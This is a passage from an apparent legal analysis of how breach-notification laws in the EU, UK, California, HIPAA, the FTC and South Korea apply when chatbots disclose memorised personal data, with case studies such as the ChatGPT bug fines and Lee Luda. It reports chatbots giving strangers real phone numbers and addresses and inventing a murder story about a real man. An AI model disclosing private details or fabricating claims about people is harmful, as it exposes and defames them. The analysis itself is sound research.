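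The provider should separate people whose data have reached someone from people whose data the model could disclose. The breach affects the first group, and the provider can look for them in the logs. The second group matters for deciding how urgently to fix the model. But if someone has stolen the weights, everyone whose data can be recovered from them may belong in the first group.

Counting outputs is a poor substitute for counting people, because one output may name several people and one person may appear in many outputs.

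Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their method could give a provider a first approximation. Suppose that the provider runs two separate tests. The first recovers details of 200 people and the second of 150, with 30 people in both. Since the first test had already found 30 of the 150, or 20%, it probably found about 20% of everyone whose data such a test can recover. The estimate is therefore

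200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 people.

The true number is probably higher. The method assumes that everyone is equally easy to find, but models repeat some people's details far more readily than others', so the same people tend to turn up in both tests. A different kind of prompt might also reveal people neither test could find.

A provider need not finish this work within 72 hours. The GDPR allows a controller to give approximate numbers and supply information in phases, so the first notification could report the disclosures found so far and explain that testing continues. The EDPB stresses that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that later proves not to be a breach. This is useful when a provider suspects that its model memorised a phone number but has not ruled out that the model guessed it by chance.

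When a model discloses personal data repeatedly, the controller must, strictly speaking, report each breach separately. However, the EDPB allows a single "bundled" notification if the breaches involve the same type of data, happened in the same way and took place over a relatively short time. If a chatbot gave out 40 phone numbers in a week, the disclosures would fit this description well. Occasional disclosures over a year, some of phone numbers and some of medical details, would not qualify for a single notification.

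### Telling the people affected

If the risk is high, the controller must tell the people affected directly unless this would take disproportionate effort. The message must describe in plain language the breach, its likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. It should also advise people how to protect themselves. The controller must send it separately from newsletters and routine updates.

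The hospital in example C can write to its patients, but the provider in example B has no relationship with the woman and may have only her phone number. If it rang to tell her that her number had leaked, she might reasonably suspect a scam. The EDPB advises controllers to be wary of using a channel that the breach has compromised, because attackers could use it to impersonate the controller. It would be safer for the provider to give her a way to verify the call, such as a notice on its official website.

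Other people may be impossible to identify, for example because an output contains a common name and a diagnosis but no address. Article 34(3)(c) applies when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB mentions unknown contact details as one possible reason. The controller must then inform people through a public announcement or a similar, equally effective measure. A press release or company blog post is not enough on its own. A chatbot provider might combine a prominent notice in its app with newspaper advertisements, because many people in the training data have never used the chatbot and would not see the notice.

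The EDPB also suggests letting people check on demand whether a breach affects them. A provider could build a page where someone enters their phone number and the software checks how strongly the model associates it with their name. The page would need to confirm that the visitor controls the number, for instance by sending it a code, or strangers could use the page to test guesses. It would also need to explain that the model might still disclose the number even if the result is negative.

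Under Article 34(3)(b), a provider does not have to tell the people affected if steps it took after the breach mean that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. Blocking a phone number in future outputs prevents new disclosures, but a stranger who has already received the number could still use it. The exception would therefore fit a case in which the provider had also contacted the recipient and had good reason to believe that they had deleted the number.

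### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would limit notification to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the plan, which also includes a standard EU reporting form and a single entry point for reports under several laws. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline.

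The member states accepted the higher threshold but hesitated over the deadline. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from 21 May, appears to change it from 96 hours back to 72. It would also have the EDPB publish separate lists of circumstances in which a breach is and is not likely to create a high risk. Controllers would still have to record every breach and assess its risk individually.

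Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position the Council agreed on 21 October restores the longer, 96-hour deadline and combines it with the high-risk threshold. Diario Sabemos gives the same deadline. Controllers would report through an entry point in each member state instead of a single European one, and The Brussels Times reports that there would also be an information point at EU level. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to Cornelißen.

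The European Parliament has not agreed its position and expects to do so in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two lead negotiators are far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda". In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

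The table shows how the Council's threshold would probably change the treatment of the examples, again assuming that each disclosure is a breach.

| Disclosure | Notify the authority now? | Tell the person now? | Notify the authority under the Council's position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: official's birthplace | No | No | No |
| B: private phone number given to an unknown user | Probably | Usually not | Usually not |
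| B: the same, but the woman is hiding from someone violent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: patient's note seen by one trusted colleague | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
| C: patient's note seen by an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Example B is the main case that would no longer have to be notified to the authority, and it is the kind that a chatbot trained on web pages is most likely to produce. A provider could record hundreds of such disclosures, each to a different user and none of them high-risk, without telling an authority about any. The authority could ask to see the provider's records, but it would first need a reason to ask. At present, notification also lets a controller get advice on whether a borderline breach is serious enough to tell the people affected. If both duties had the same threshold, the controller would usually have to decide this before contacting the authority.

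The longer deadline would matter much less. A fourth day might help a provider repeat an attack and search its logs, but the deadline would still be far shorter than the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow.

Another part of the package could make some memorised outputs easier to classify as breaches. Under the Council of the EU's position, as Cornelißen describes it, a company that finds leftover sensitive data, such as health information, in its training data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The Council's May text applies the same duties to sensitive data in the model itself. If a chatbot then disclosed somebody's diagnosis, its provider could no longer argue that output safeguards were optional. Such a disclosure would often also be serious enough to pass the higher threshold.

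## What have regulators done when chatbots exposed personal data?

Authorities in Italy and South Korea have each penalised OpenAI for failing to notify them of a data breach caused by a software fault. None of the cases in the table led to a penalty for failing to report that a model had repeated memorised personal data.

| Case | How the personal data got out | Penalty for failing to notify? | Outcome |
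|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fault, Italy | A bug showed users other people's data | Yes, €320,000 | A court annulled the decision in 2026 |
| ChatGPT fault, South Korea | The same bug | Yes, 3.6 million won | Penalty in 2023 |
| Lee Luda, South Korea | The chatbot copied private messages from a database | No | Fine for unlawful use; a court also awarded damages, and the company appealed |
| False murder story, Norway | ChatGPT mixed true family details with invented crimes | No, the complaint concerns accuracy | No known decision |
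| Home addresses and phone numbers, 2025–2026 | Web search or memorisation | None known | Press reports |
| Public employees, Denmark | Staff gave citizens' data to chatbots | None reported | At least 77 breach notifications |

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. The bug also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The fullest official account is in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), fined OpenAI. Faulty code had duplicated some of the traffic between users and the chatbot and sent the copies to the wrong people, so the data came from live accounts rather than the model's weights.

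A user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, nearly seven hours after it began. OpenAI fixed it that day and used its logs to identify the users whose data the bug might have exposed, including 440 in Italy. It notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, within 72 hours, and emailed the users the next day. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the incident from the press.

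OpenAI said that it was about to open an Irish subsidiary and had expected the Irish authority to pass the information on. But the subsidiary did not exist until 24 March, the day after the notification. The Garante held that OpenAI, which then had no EU establishment, should have notified it directly.

The Garante treated the incident as a notifiable breach even though nobody had attacked OpenAI, which supports the view that a breach of security does not require an intruder. The case is weaker support for treating a model's repetition of memorised data as a breach, because in this incident the software had clearly malfunctioned.

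OpenAI said it had considered the risk low and had emailed its users voluntarily. But in its charges, the Garante treated the emails as an admission that the risk was high, because the GDPR requires a controller to tell people about a breach only when it is. If other authorities reasoned the same way, providers might become less willing to warn people voluntarily.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

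Ten days after the fault, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the order on 11 April 2023, subject to several conditions. One required OpenAI to let people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in the chatbot's answers, or to delete the data if correction was impossible. OpenAI later told the Garante that when it could not correct the model, it blocked the information from appearing in outputs. Someone whose phone number ChatGPT discloses could therefore ask OpenAI to block it without proving that a breach had occurred.

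In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI a total of €15 million. Only €320,000, about 2%, was for the missing notification. The Garante considered that infringement minor because it involved few Italians and no especially sensitive data, and because OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and had at least notified one authority. Another €9 million was for failings that included not showing that OpenAI had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. The remaining €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

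The Garante's charges covered ChatGPT as it operated on 30 March 2023, so they did not cover the extraction of training data that Milad Nasr and colleagues reported to OpenAI that August, although it brought the charges two months after the researchers published their paper.

OpenAI's evidence to the Garante is still relevant to memorised data. The company argued, much as Hamburg's authority does, that a model is not a database and that personal data are "dematerialised" once software has split them into tokens. None of the infringements the Garante found depended on whether this was right. OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to give out private or sensitive information, even if it was publicly available on the web. If ChatGPT did disclose such information, OpenAI would therefore struggle to deny that a safeguard had failed.

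OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled it in full on 18 March. The court held that the Garante had lost the power to adopt the decision once the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Irish authority then became the lead authority for OpenAI, and the Garante should have transferred the case to it.

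The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by that date. In its view, the failure to notify was complete once the 72 hours had passed. The court replied that the transfer rule applied to every case still awaiting a final decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody could tell which authority was competent without first deciding what kind of infringement had taken place.

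The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante, which was a separate ground of appeal. The Garante has since removed its decision from its website, describing the removal as temporary. The decision's reasoning about notification has not been overturned on the merits, but it no longer has any legal force. Under the court's ruling, any further action over the bug would fall to the Irish authority, which OpenAI did notify.

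### South Korea's penalty for the same fault

The bug also affected 687 people in South Korea. According to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of recognising it. The PIPC did not penalise OpenAI for poor security, because it found that the company had not neglected the precautions normally expected.

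The PIPC therefore treated the duty to report as separate from fault, as the CNIL does in its guidance on extraction.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The case that most resembles regurgitation, also from South Korea, involved Lee Luda, or Iruda, a chatbot made by the start-up Scatter Lab with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In January 2021, Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* reported that users of another Scatter Lab app, Science of Love, were complaining that their private conversations, including real names, seemed to have leaked. The conversations came from KakaoTalk, a messaging service.

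Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains that Scatter Lab had trained the model behind its chatbot, Lee Luda, on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It had also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which Lee Luda selected its replies. A user who recognised a private message was therefore probably reading a copy from the database rather than something the model had memorised, though this would have made little difference to the woman who wrote it.

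The PIPC fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, in April 2021. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* does not list failure to report a leak among the violations. The central finding was that Scatter Lab had used the messages for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. The terms of its apps mentioned "new service development", but the PIPC held that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

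Treating the case as unlawful use makes sense for most of the messages, because Scatter Lab meant its chatbot to repeat them. It makes less sense for a message that contained somebody's real name, because the company presumably did not intend to reveal whose conversation it was. Under the GDPR, one could reasonably argue that its safeguards had failed.

Scatter Lab had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. They stayed there for over a year. The PIPC treated this, too, as unlawful sharing, not as an unreported leak. It relied on a rule that pseudonymised data given to others must not contain information that can identify people.

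Some of the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used also sued the company. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that a Seoul court ruled for them in June 2025 because the company had not obtained meaningful consent. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person and that Scatter Lab appealed. The ruling was about consent, although Lee's headline calls the case a data-breach lawsuit. If all 600,000 people received the lowest amount, the total would be 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the PIPC's fine.

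### ChatGPT's false story about a Norwegian man

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. Euronews (2025) reports that the chatbot described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. ChatGPT invented the crimes but correctly stated the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, rather than the breach rules. Accuracy was the simpler argument because noyb only had to show that the answer was false. To establish a breach, it would have had to show where the true details came from, and only OpenAI could check whether they were in the training data.

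ChatGPT may well have memorised the true details. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the false story stopped appearing after an update. noyb links this to ChatGPT now searching the web when someone asks about a person, which suggests that the original answer came from the model alone. ChatGPT could have guessed the number and sex of the children, but it is less likely to have guessed the home town correctly.

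Noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's US company, hoping that the Norwegian authority would decide it was competent to investigate. No authority appears to have published a decision on the complaint. Complaints that go to Ireland can end without a ruling. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded an amicable settlement of a different complaint about OpenAI in May 2025. The complainant had filed it in the Netherlands 19 months earlier, and it took six months to reach Ireland.

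### Reports of real addresses and phone numbers

Journalists have also found chatbots giving out correct contact details. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that it had asked the chatbot Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. A prompt could be just the person's name followed by "address".

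In May 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered continuing research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student in the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, and two collaborators, according to the lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A Gizmodo writer then described a similar experience in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), although the address and number were both out of date.

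These reports show that chatbots disclose private individuals' contact details, but not that the models had memorised them. Grok and ChatGPT can search the web, so they may be repeating listings from data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal information. Sherman's article is mainly about these brokers. An outdated address could come from old training data or from an old listing that is still online. Repeating the question with web search switched off would help to distinguish memorised details from search results.

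Gizmodo points out that American cities once distributed phone books containing nearly everybody's number and address. People could ask the phone company not to list them, but someone who does not know that a chatbot gives out their number cannot object. This difference weakens the comparison if a provider uses it to argue that such details are harmless.

### Breach notifications in Denmark

The Danish authority receives many breach notifications about chatbots, but they concern what employees enter into the chatbots. From the start of 2024 until October 2026, it received at least 77 such notifications about public employees, according to figures that the broadcaster TV 2 obtained through a request for access to documents and B.T. reported. Of these, 49 came in 2026, or about five a month, compared with just over one a month in the previous two years.

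The employees had shared names, national identity numbers and health information, among other things. One employee of an after-school club uploaded photographs of the children to get "funny football pictures" for the World Cup. Most of the organisations already had internal rules on using AI. The authority concluded that rules alone are often not enough and suggested logging employees' use of AI and making spot checks.

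The increase may reflect greater use of chatbots, better detection or both. These breaches are much easier to report than a memorised output. An employer can find out which employee shared the data and whose data they were, without knowing anything about the model.

### Supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, so it would probably handle a major case about memorised data. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, reviews its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The chapters on data protection cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. No chapter title mentions memorisation or breach notification, although memorisation would fit naturally in the chapter on data minimisation.

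This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The Commission uses it to influence products before they reach the European market. It could therefore lead a provider to remove phone numbers from its training data, but it is not designed to find out what a chatbot has output to users since launch.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had agreed not to train models on private communications. They had planned to use data from email and messaging accounts that users connect to AI agents. The Commission considers such training incompatible with the GDPR, partly because the people who write to those users are unlikely to know about it. Scatter Lab did train its model on private messages, and the PIPC acted only after the chatbot was in use. A model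 cannot memorise messages that are not in its training data, so intervening before training protects people better than a notification after the disclosure.

### Why are there no penalties over memorised outputs?

Two explanations seem strongest: memorised disclosures are hard to detect, and authorities have easier legal grounds for acting against a provider.

The ChatGPT bug came to light quickly because users saw other people's data on their own screens. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number and gets it has little reason to complain, and the stranger never sees the conversation. OpenAI could also identify the subscribers whose data the bug exposed and email them within four days, but it has no comparable list of the people whose details its models have memorised.

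Before an authority could punish a provider for not reporting a memorised output, it would have to establish whether there had been a breach of security and when the provider became aware of it. It was much simpler to show that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training in time. The Garante asked for the company's documents and found that OpenAI's first draft assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

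A finding about training also covers more people. The Garante noted that OpenAI's training could have involved anyone in Italy with information on the public web, while the bug affected 440 Italian users. On OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million, the GDPR would also have allowed a higher maximum fine for breaking its basic principles (about €38 million) than for failing to notify (about €19 million).

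Disclosures of memorised personal data may also be rare in ordinary use, since providers train chatbots to refuse requests for private details. But a popular chatbot would produce some disclosures even at a very low rate, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is harder to judge how often providers know about a disclosure and do not report it. Providers have little financial reason to report, since one of the two fines for failing to notify was under $3,000 and a court has annulled the other. But they may have notified authorities without the public finding out. The Danish authority's announcement gave no figures, and the number of notifications became public only because TV 2 asked for it.

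## How do breach laws outside the EU apply?

The GDPR protects almost any information about a person, and whether an organisation must report a breach depends on an assessment of the risk. Most American breach laws instead list the kinds of data they cover, and some require notice of any breach involving those data, however small the risk. An output can therefore be notifiable in the UK but not in California.

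### California's list of protected data

Every US state has its own breach notification law. These laws typically apply when an unauthorised person acquires listed types of computerised data, and they exclude information from public records. The current text of section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446*, defines a breach as unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information a business maintains.

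"Personal information" is much narrower here than "personal data" in the GDPR. It mainly covers a person's name combined with at least one item from a list that includes social security and other government identification numbers, bank or card numbers with any code needed to use them, medical and health insurance information, genetic data and some biometric data. It also covers a username or email address combined with a password that opens the account.

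Phone numbers, home addresses and dates of birth are not on the list, so in example B the provider has no duty under this law to tell the woman that its chatbot gave out her number, even if she is hiding from a violent former partner. The law would also not cover most of the personal data that researchers have extracted from models. The phone numbers and email addresses that Nasr's team obtained from ChatGPT would not have required any notice on their own, even if they had all belonged to Californians.

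The hospital in example C is in a different position because a diagnosis is on the list. Anyone outside the hospital who reads a patient's name and diagnosis in the model's output has probably acquired medical information without authorisation. DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary of the statute, lists no risk-of-harm threshold, so the hospital would have to tell the patient even if it trusted the recipient to delete the text. Many other states don't require notice when harm is unlikely.

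California law makes an exception for employees and agents who acquire information in good faith for the business's purposes, as long as they do not misuse it or pass it on. This would usually cover an employee who sees the wrong patient's note while drafting a letter, but it does not cover members of the public, even if they also acted in good faith.

The exclusion for public information covers only information lawfully available from government records. Suppose a chatbot tells users that a singer has diabetes, which it learned from the singer's newspaper interviews. The output combines a name with medical information, and the exclusion doesn't apply because newspapers are not government records. It would still be hard to argue that a user acquired the information without authorisation, or that the output compromised its confidentiality, because the singer had already made it public.

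An output may also contain only part of the combination the law protects. If a user types a man's name and the model supplies his social security number, the provider could argue that the user acquired only a number. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the user ends up with both the name and the number.

Since 1 January 2026, businesses have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify the Californians affected. The law previously set no fixed deadline. A business notifying more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the state's Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them. A company that holds the data for somebody else must tell the owner immediately. The owner then has 30 days from that warning, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement*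 (2025).

A business may take longer to give notice if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach. This exception could be important for language models, because a provider may need months to find out whose details its model can disclose. The provider would find it harder to justify delaying notice to someone whose diagnosis it had already found in its logs.

### California's 2024 law on AI systems

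The breach law covers only information that a business "maintains". A provider that has deleted its training data and kept only the model could argue that it no longer maintains any personal information. A California law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), might seem to rule out that argument because it recognises that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

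However, AB 1008 changes only section 1798.140, which contains the definitions for the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The breach law, section 1798.82, is not part of that Act and has its own definition of personal information. AB 1008 therefore affects people's rights to see, correct and delete their data and to stop its sale, but not their right to be told about a breach. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo for California's privacy agency, Mahoney (2024) recommended supporting the bill because it would help people exercise their CCPA rights.

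The CCPA does let consumers sue if a business's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft or unauthorised disclosure of their data, under section 1798.150, which FindLaw reproduces. They can each claim $100 to $750 per incident, or their actual losses if these are higher. The state adjusts the dollar amounts periodically. If a model disclosed the social security numbers of 1,000 people, the statutory damages would be between $100,000 and $750,000. But this section takes its list of protected data from another statute, section 1798.81.5, not from the definition that AB 1008 changed. That list is similar to the one in the breach law, so the woman in example B could not sue under this section over her phone number.

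AB 1008 could still help someone argue that a model holds personal information under the breach law. Mahoney said the bill restated existing law. If AI systems could already contain personal information before AB 1008, the same reasoning might apply to section 1798.82, which is not limited to particular file formats. A court could equally infer that the legislature chose to change one definition but not the breach law's. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) also disputed that the bill merely clarified the law, calling the wording on AI "inaccurate and misleading".

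Even for consumer rights, it is unclear whether AB 1008 treats a model's weights as personal information. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* shows that an earlier draft mentioned "model weights", but the final text refers to "systems" without defining them. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, notes that under a legislative analysis from August 2024, companies could comply with a deletion request by filtering outputs. This suggests that the legislature was more concerned with what a system discloses than with what its weights contain. In Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took a firmer view and expressed surprise at the Hamburg authority's position that models do not store personal data.

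The earlier draft would also have helped the woman in example B, because it did not treat information that a company had gathered by mass scraping as "publicly available". The final version has no such rule. It treats information as publicly available if the consumer disclosed it to someone who then made it available, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. Whether she can ask the provider to delete her number may therefore depend on whether she gave it to the club for members only.

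Another bill, AB 1337, would add the same wording on AI systems to California's privacy law for public agencies from 2028. GovBuddy's *AB 1337* records that the bill's author cancelled a committee hearing in June 2026, when the bill had not yet passed the second chamber.

### Patient data under HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to organisations such as hospitals and health insurers, and to the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. Its current breach rule, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, presumes a breach if somebody acquires, sees, uses or discloses patient data in a way that HIPAA's privacy rules do not permit. The rule is easier to apply to a language model than the GDPR is, because it does not require a breach of security. A hospital therefore cannot avoid notification by arguing that its model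 worked as designed.

The hospital can rebut the presumption by demonstrating a low probability that someone has compromised the data. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors, and all of them count against the hospital if a stranger reads the note in example C:

- **The data.** The note contains a name and a diagnosis, so nobody has to work out whose it is.
- **The recipient.** The hospital does not know the reader, who has no professional duty of confidentiality.
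- **Whether anyone acquired or viewed the data.** The reader saw the note on a screen.
- **Mitigation.** The hospital can block the output in future, but it cannot confirm that the reader has deleted the text.

If the output had contained only a code number and a routine procedure, the first factor would have favoured the hospital.

HIPAA also gives clearer guidance than the GDPR on a colleague who sees the wrong note. Unintentional access by a member of staff is not a breach if they act in good faith and within their authority, and nobody later misuses the information. The exception would probably cover a secretary who unexpectedly sees another patient's note while drafting a letter, but it would not cover one who typed a neighbour's name out of curiosity.

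If someone steals the model, the hospital first has to decide whether the model's weights contain patient data. If they do, the thief has acquired those data, and the hospital has to show that the data are still unlikely to have been compromised.

The hospital has to notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital is also treated as knowing what its employees and agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. An American hospital that never reads its logs may therefore miss the deadline for notifying patients of disclosures recorded in them, whereas the GDPR's 72-hour period would probably not have started.

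If a breach involves fewer than 500 people, the hospital can record it and report it to the federal health department up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. For larger breaches, it must notify the department at the same time as the patients. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, it must also notify prominent local media.

A hospital covered by HIPAA must still meet California's deadline for telling patients about a breach. If its notice meets the federal content requirements, it also satisfies California's, but the rest of the state law still applies. Suppose that on 10 November 2026 a Californian hospital discovers that its model has shown one patient's note to a stranger. HIPAA would give it until 9 January 2027 to tell the patient, but California's breach law would require it to do so by 10 December. The hospital could wait until 1 March to tell the federal health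 department. Under the GDPR, it would normally have to notify the data protection authority by 13 November.

### Health apps and the Federal Trade Commission

HIPAA does not cover many companies that hold health information. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* explains that HIPAA does not typically apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, but that the Health Breach Notification Rule may apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. The rule excludes organisations that HIPAA covers, so it does not apply to the hospital in example C.

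The FTC's rule applies to "personal health records", which are electronic records of identifiable health information that can draw on several sources and are managed by or primarily for the individual. An app that combines a user's symptom notes with fitness tracker data could qualify. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, a breach occurs when someone acquires information from such a record "without the authorization of the individual".

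This wording specifies who must authorise a disclosure, which the GDPR does not. Under the FTC's rule, the company's own permission is not enough. The FTC has also warned that companies do not obtain meaningful consent by burying a notice in a long privacy policy. An app developer therefore could not rely on an obscure clause about "improving our services" if its chatbot repeated one user's diagnosis to another.

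In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its *Health Breach Notification Rule* to make clear that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure and is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior". The FTC had already applied this view in two cases in 2023. It alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had shared users' health information with advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google without permission or notice. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, and the developer of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000 over similar allegations.

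In both cases, the companies had sent the data deliberately, which under the GDPR would probably be unlawful but not a breach of security. The FTC still treated it as a breach. The argument that a chatbot did what its developer built it to do is therefore even weaker under the FTC's approach than in Europe.

An app developer could still argue that the rule protects information only while it is "in a personal health record", and that a copy in a model's weights is no longer in one. The FTC could reply that the information came from the record and reached a stranger without the user's authorisation, which is the harm the rule addresses. The rule is much less likely to cover a general chatbot that repeats a diagnosis from a public web forum, because that information did not come from a personal health record.

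The deadlines resemble HIPAA's. The company must notify the people affected within 60 days of when it knew, or reasonably should have known, of the breach. If the breach involves at least 500 people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time. It must report smaller breaches to the FTC in an annual log.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of a breach and its 72-hour deadline after leaving the EU, so the main difference could be how its regulator interprets them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that models can "inadvertently contain personal data". It tells developers who supply models to others to assess whether the models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack (*How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*).

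Much of this guidance concerns older kinds of model than chatbots. In one example, a model predicted the right dose of a blood-thinning drug, and attackers who knew some demographic details about patients in the training data could infer their genetic markers. In another, researchers reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system, and people could match them to the right individuals with 95% accuracy. The ICO also notes that some models, such as support vector machines, store some of their training examples by design. If those examples are personal data, it treats supplying the model as a transfer of personal data.

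In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO maintains that people have rights over their data in the training set, the outputs and "the model itself". According to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ICO also wants developers to design systems that let them identify a particular person's data within the model. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, but the ICO's position makes it hard for a provider to argue that its model's weights fall outside data protection law altogether.

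The ICO suggests monitoring queries to a model for signs of an attack and promptly investigating suspicious activity. In its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, it expects organisations to limit how many queries a person can make and to prevent unauthorised extraction from the system or its training data. It also suggests paying outsiders who report weaknesses ("bug bounties") as a way to identify possible personal data breaches. The ICO therefore seems to expect that a weakness in an AI system can lead to a notifiable breach, though the toolkit does not explain when an extracted phone number would count as one.

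Denmark's data protection authority has been more explicit. It does not regard models as personal data, but Francis and colleagues report that its 2023 guidance would treat an attack that re-identifies people from a model as a data breach.

Nothing in the ICO's guidance suggests a different result from the EU's for examples B and C.

### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also covers phone numbers. Rules that took effect in September 2023 extended the deadline for reporting a leak from 24 to 72 hours.

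Under Korea's 2023 rules, an organisation must tell people about a leak of their data even if the risk is low. It has to report the leak to the authorities only if at least 1,000 people are affected, the leak includes sensitive data or official identification numbers, or someone gained unlawful access from outside. If the disclosure in example B counts as a leak, the provider would have to tell the woman but usually wouldn't have to report it to the authorities. Under the GDPR, it would probably have to notify the authority, but it usually wouldn't have to tell her. The Korean approach would help her more, because she would know to watch for unwanted calls. But the authorities would be less likely to notice if the same chatbot was giving out many people's numbers, one at a time.

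### The same outputs under different laws

The table assumes that an authority or court would treat each output as a disclosure by the organisation responsible for the model. In example C, a stranger outside the hospital has read the note.

| Law | Trigger | Data covered | Public data | Risk threshold | Deadline | Example B: private phone number | Example C: patient's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
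| UK GDPR (same rules as the EU) | Breach of security leading to unauthorised disclosure or access | Any personal data | Covered, but the risk may be lower | Authority: unless a risk is unlikely. Individuals: high risk | 72 hours for the authority | Probably, to the authority only | Yes, to the authority and the patient |
| California's breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of computerised data | Name plus a listed item, or login details | Government records excluded | None | 30 days for individuals | No | Yes, to the patient |
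| HIPAA | Use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit | Patient data held by covered organisations and their business associates | No separate exclusion in the breach rule | Presumed breach unless compromise is improbable | 60 days for individuals; annual report for small breaches | No | Yes, to the patient and the health department |
| FTC health breach rule | Acquisition without the individual's authorisation | Health information in a personal health record | No separate exclusion | None | 60 days for individuals; annual report for small breaches | No | Not for a hospital; arguably for a health app |
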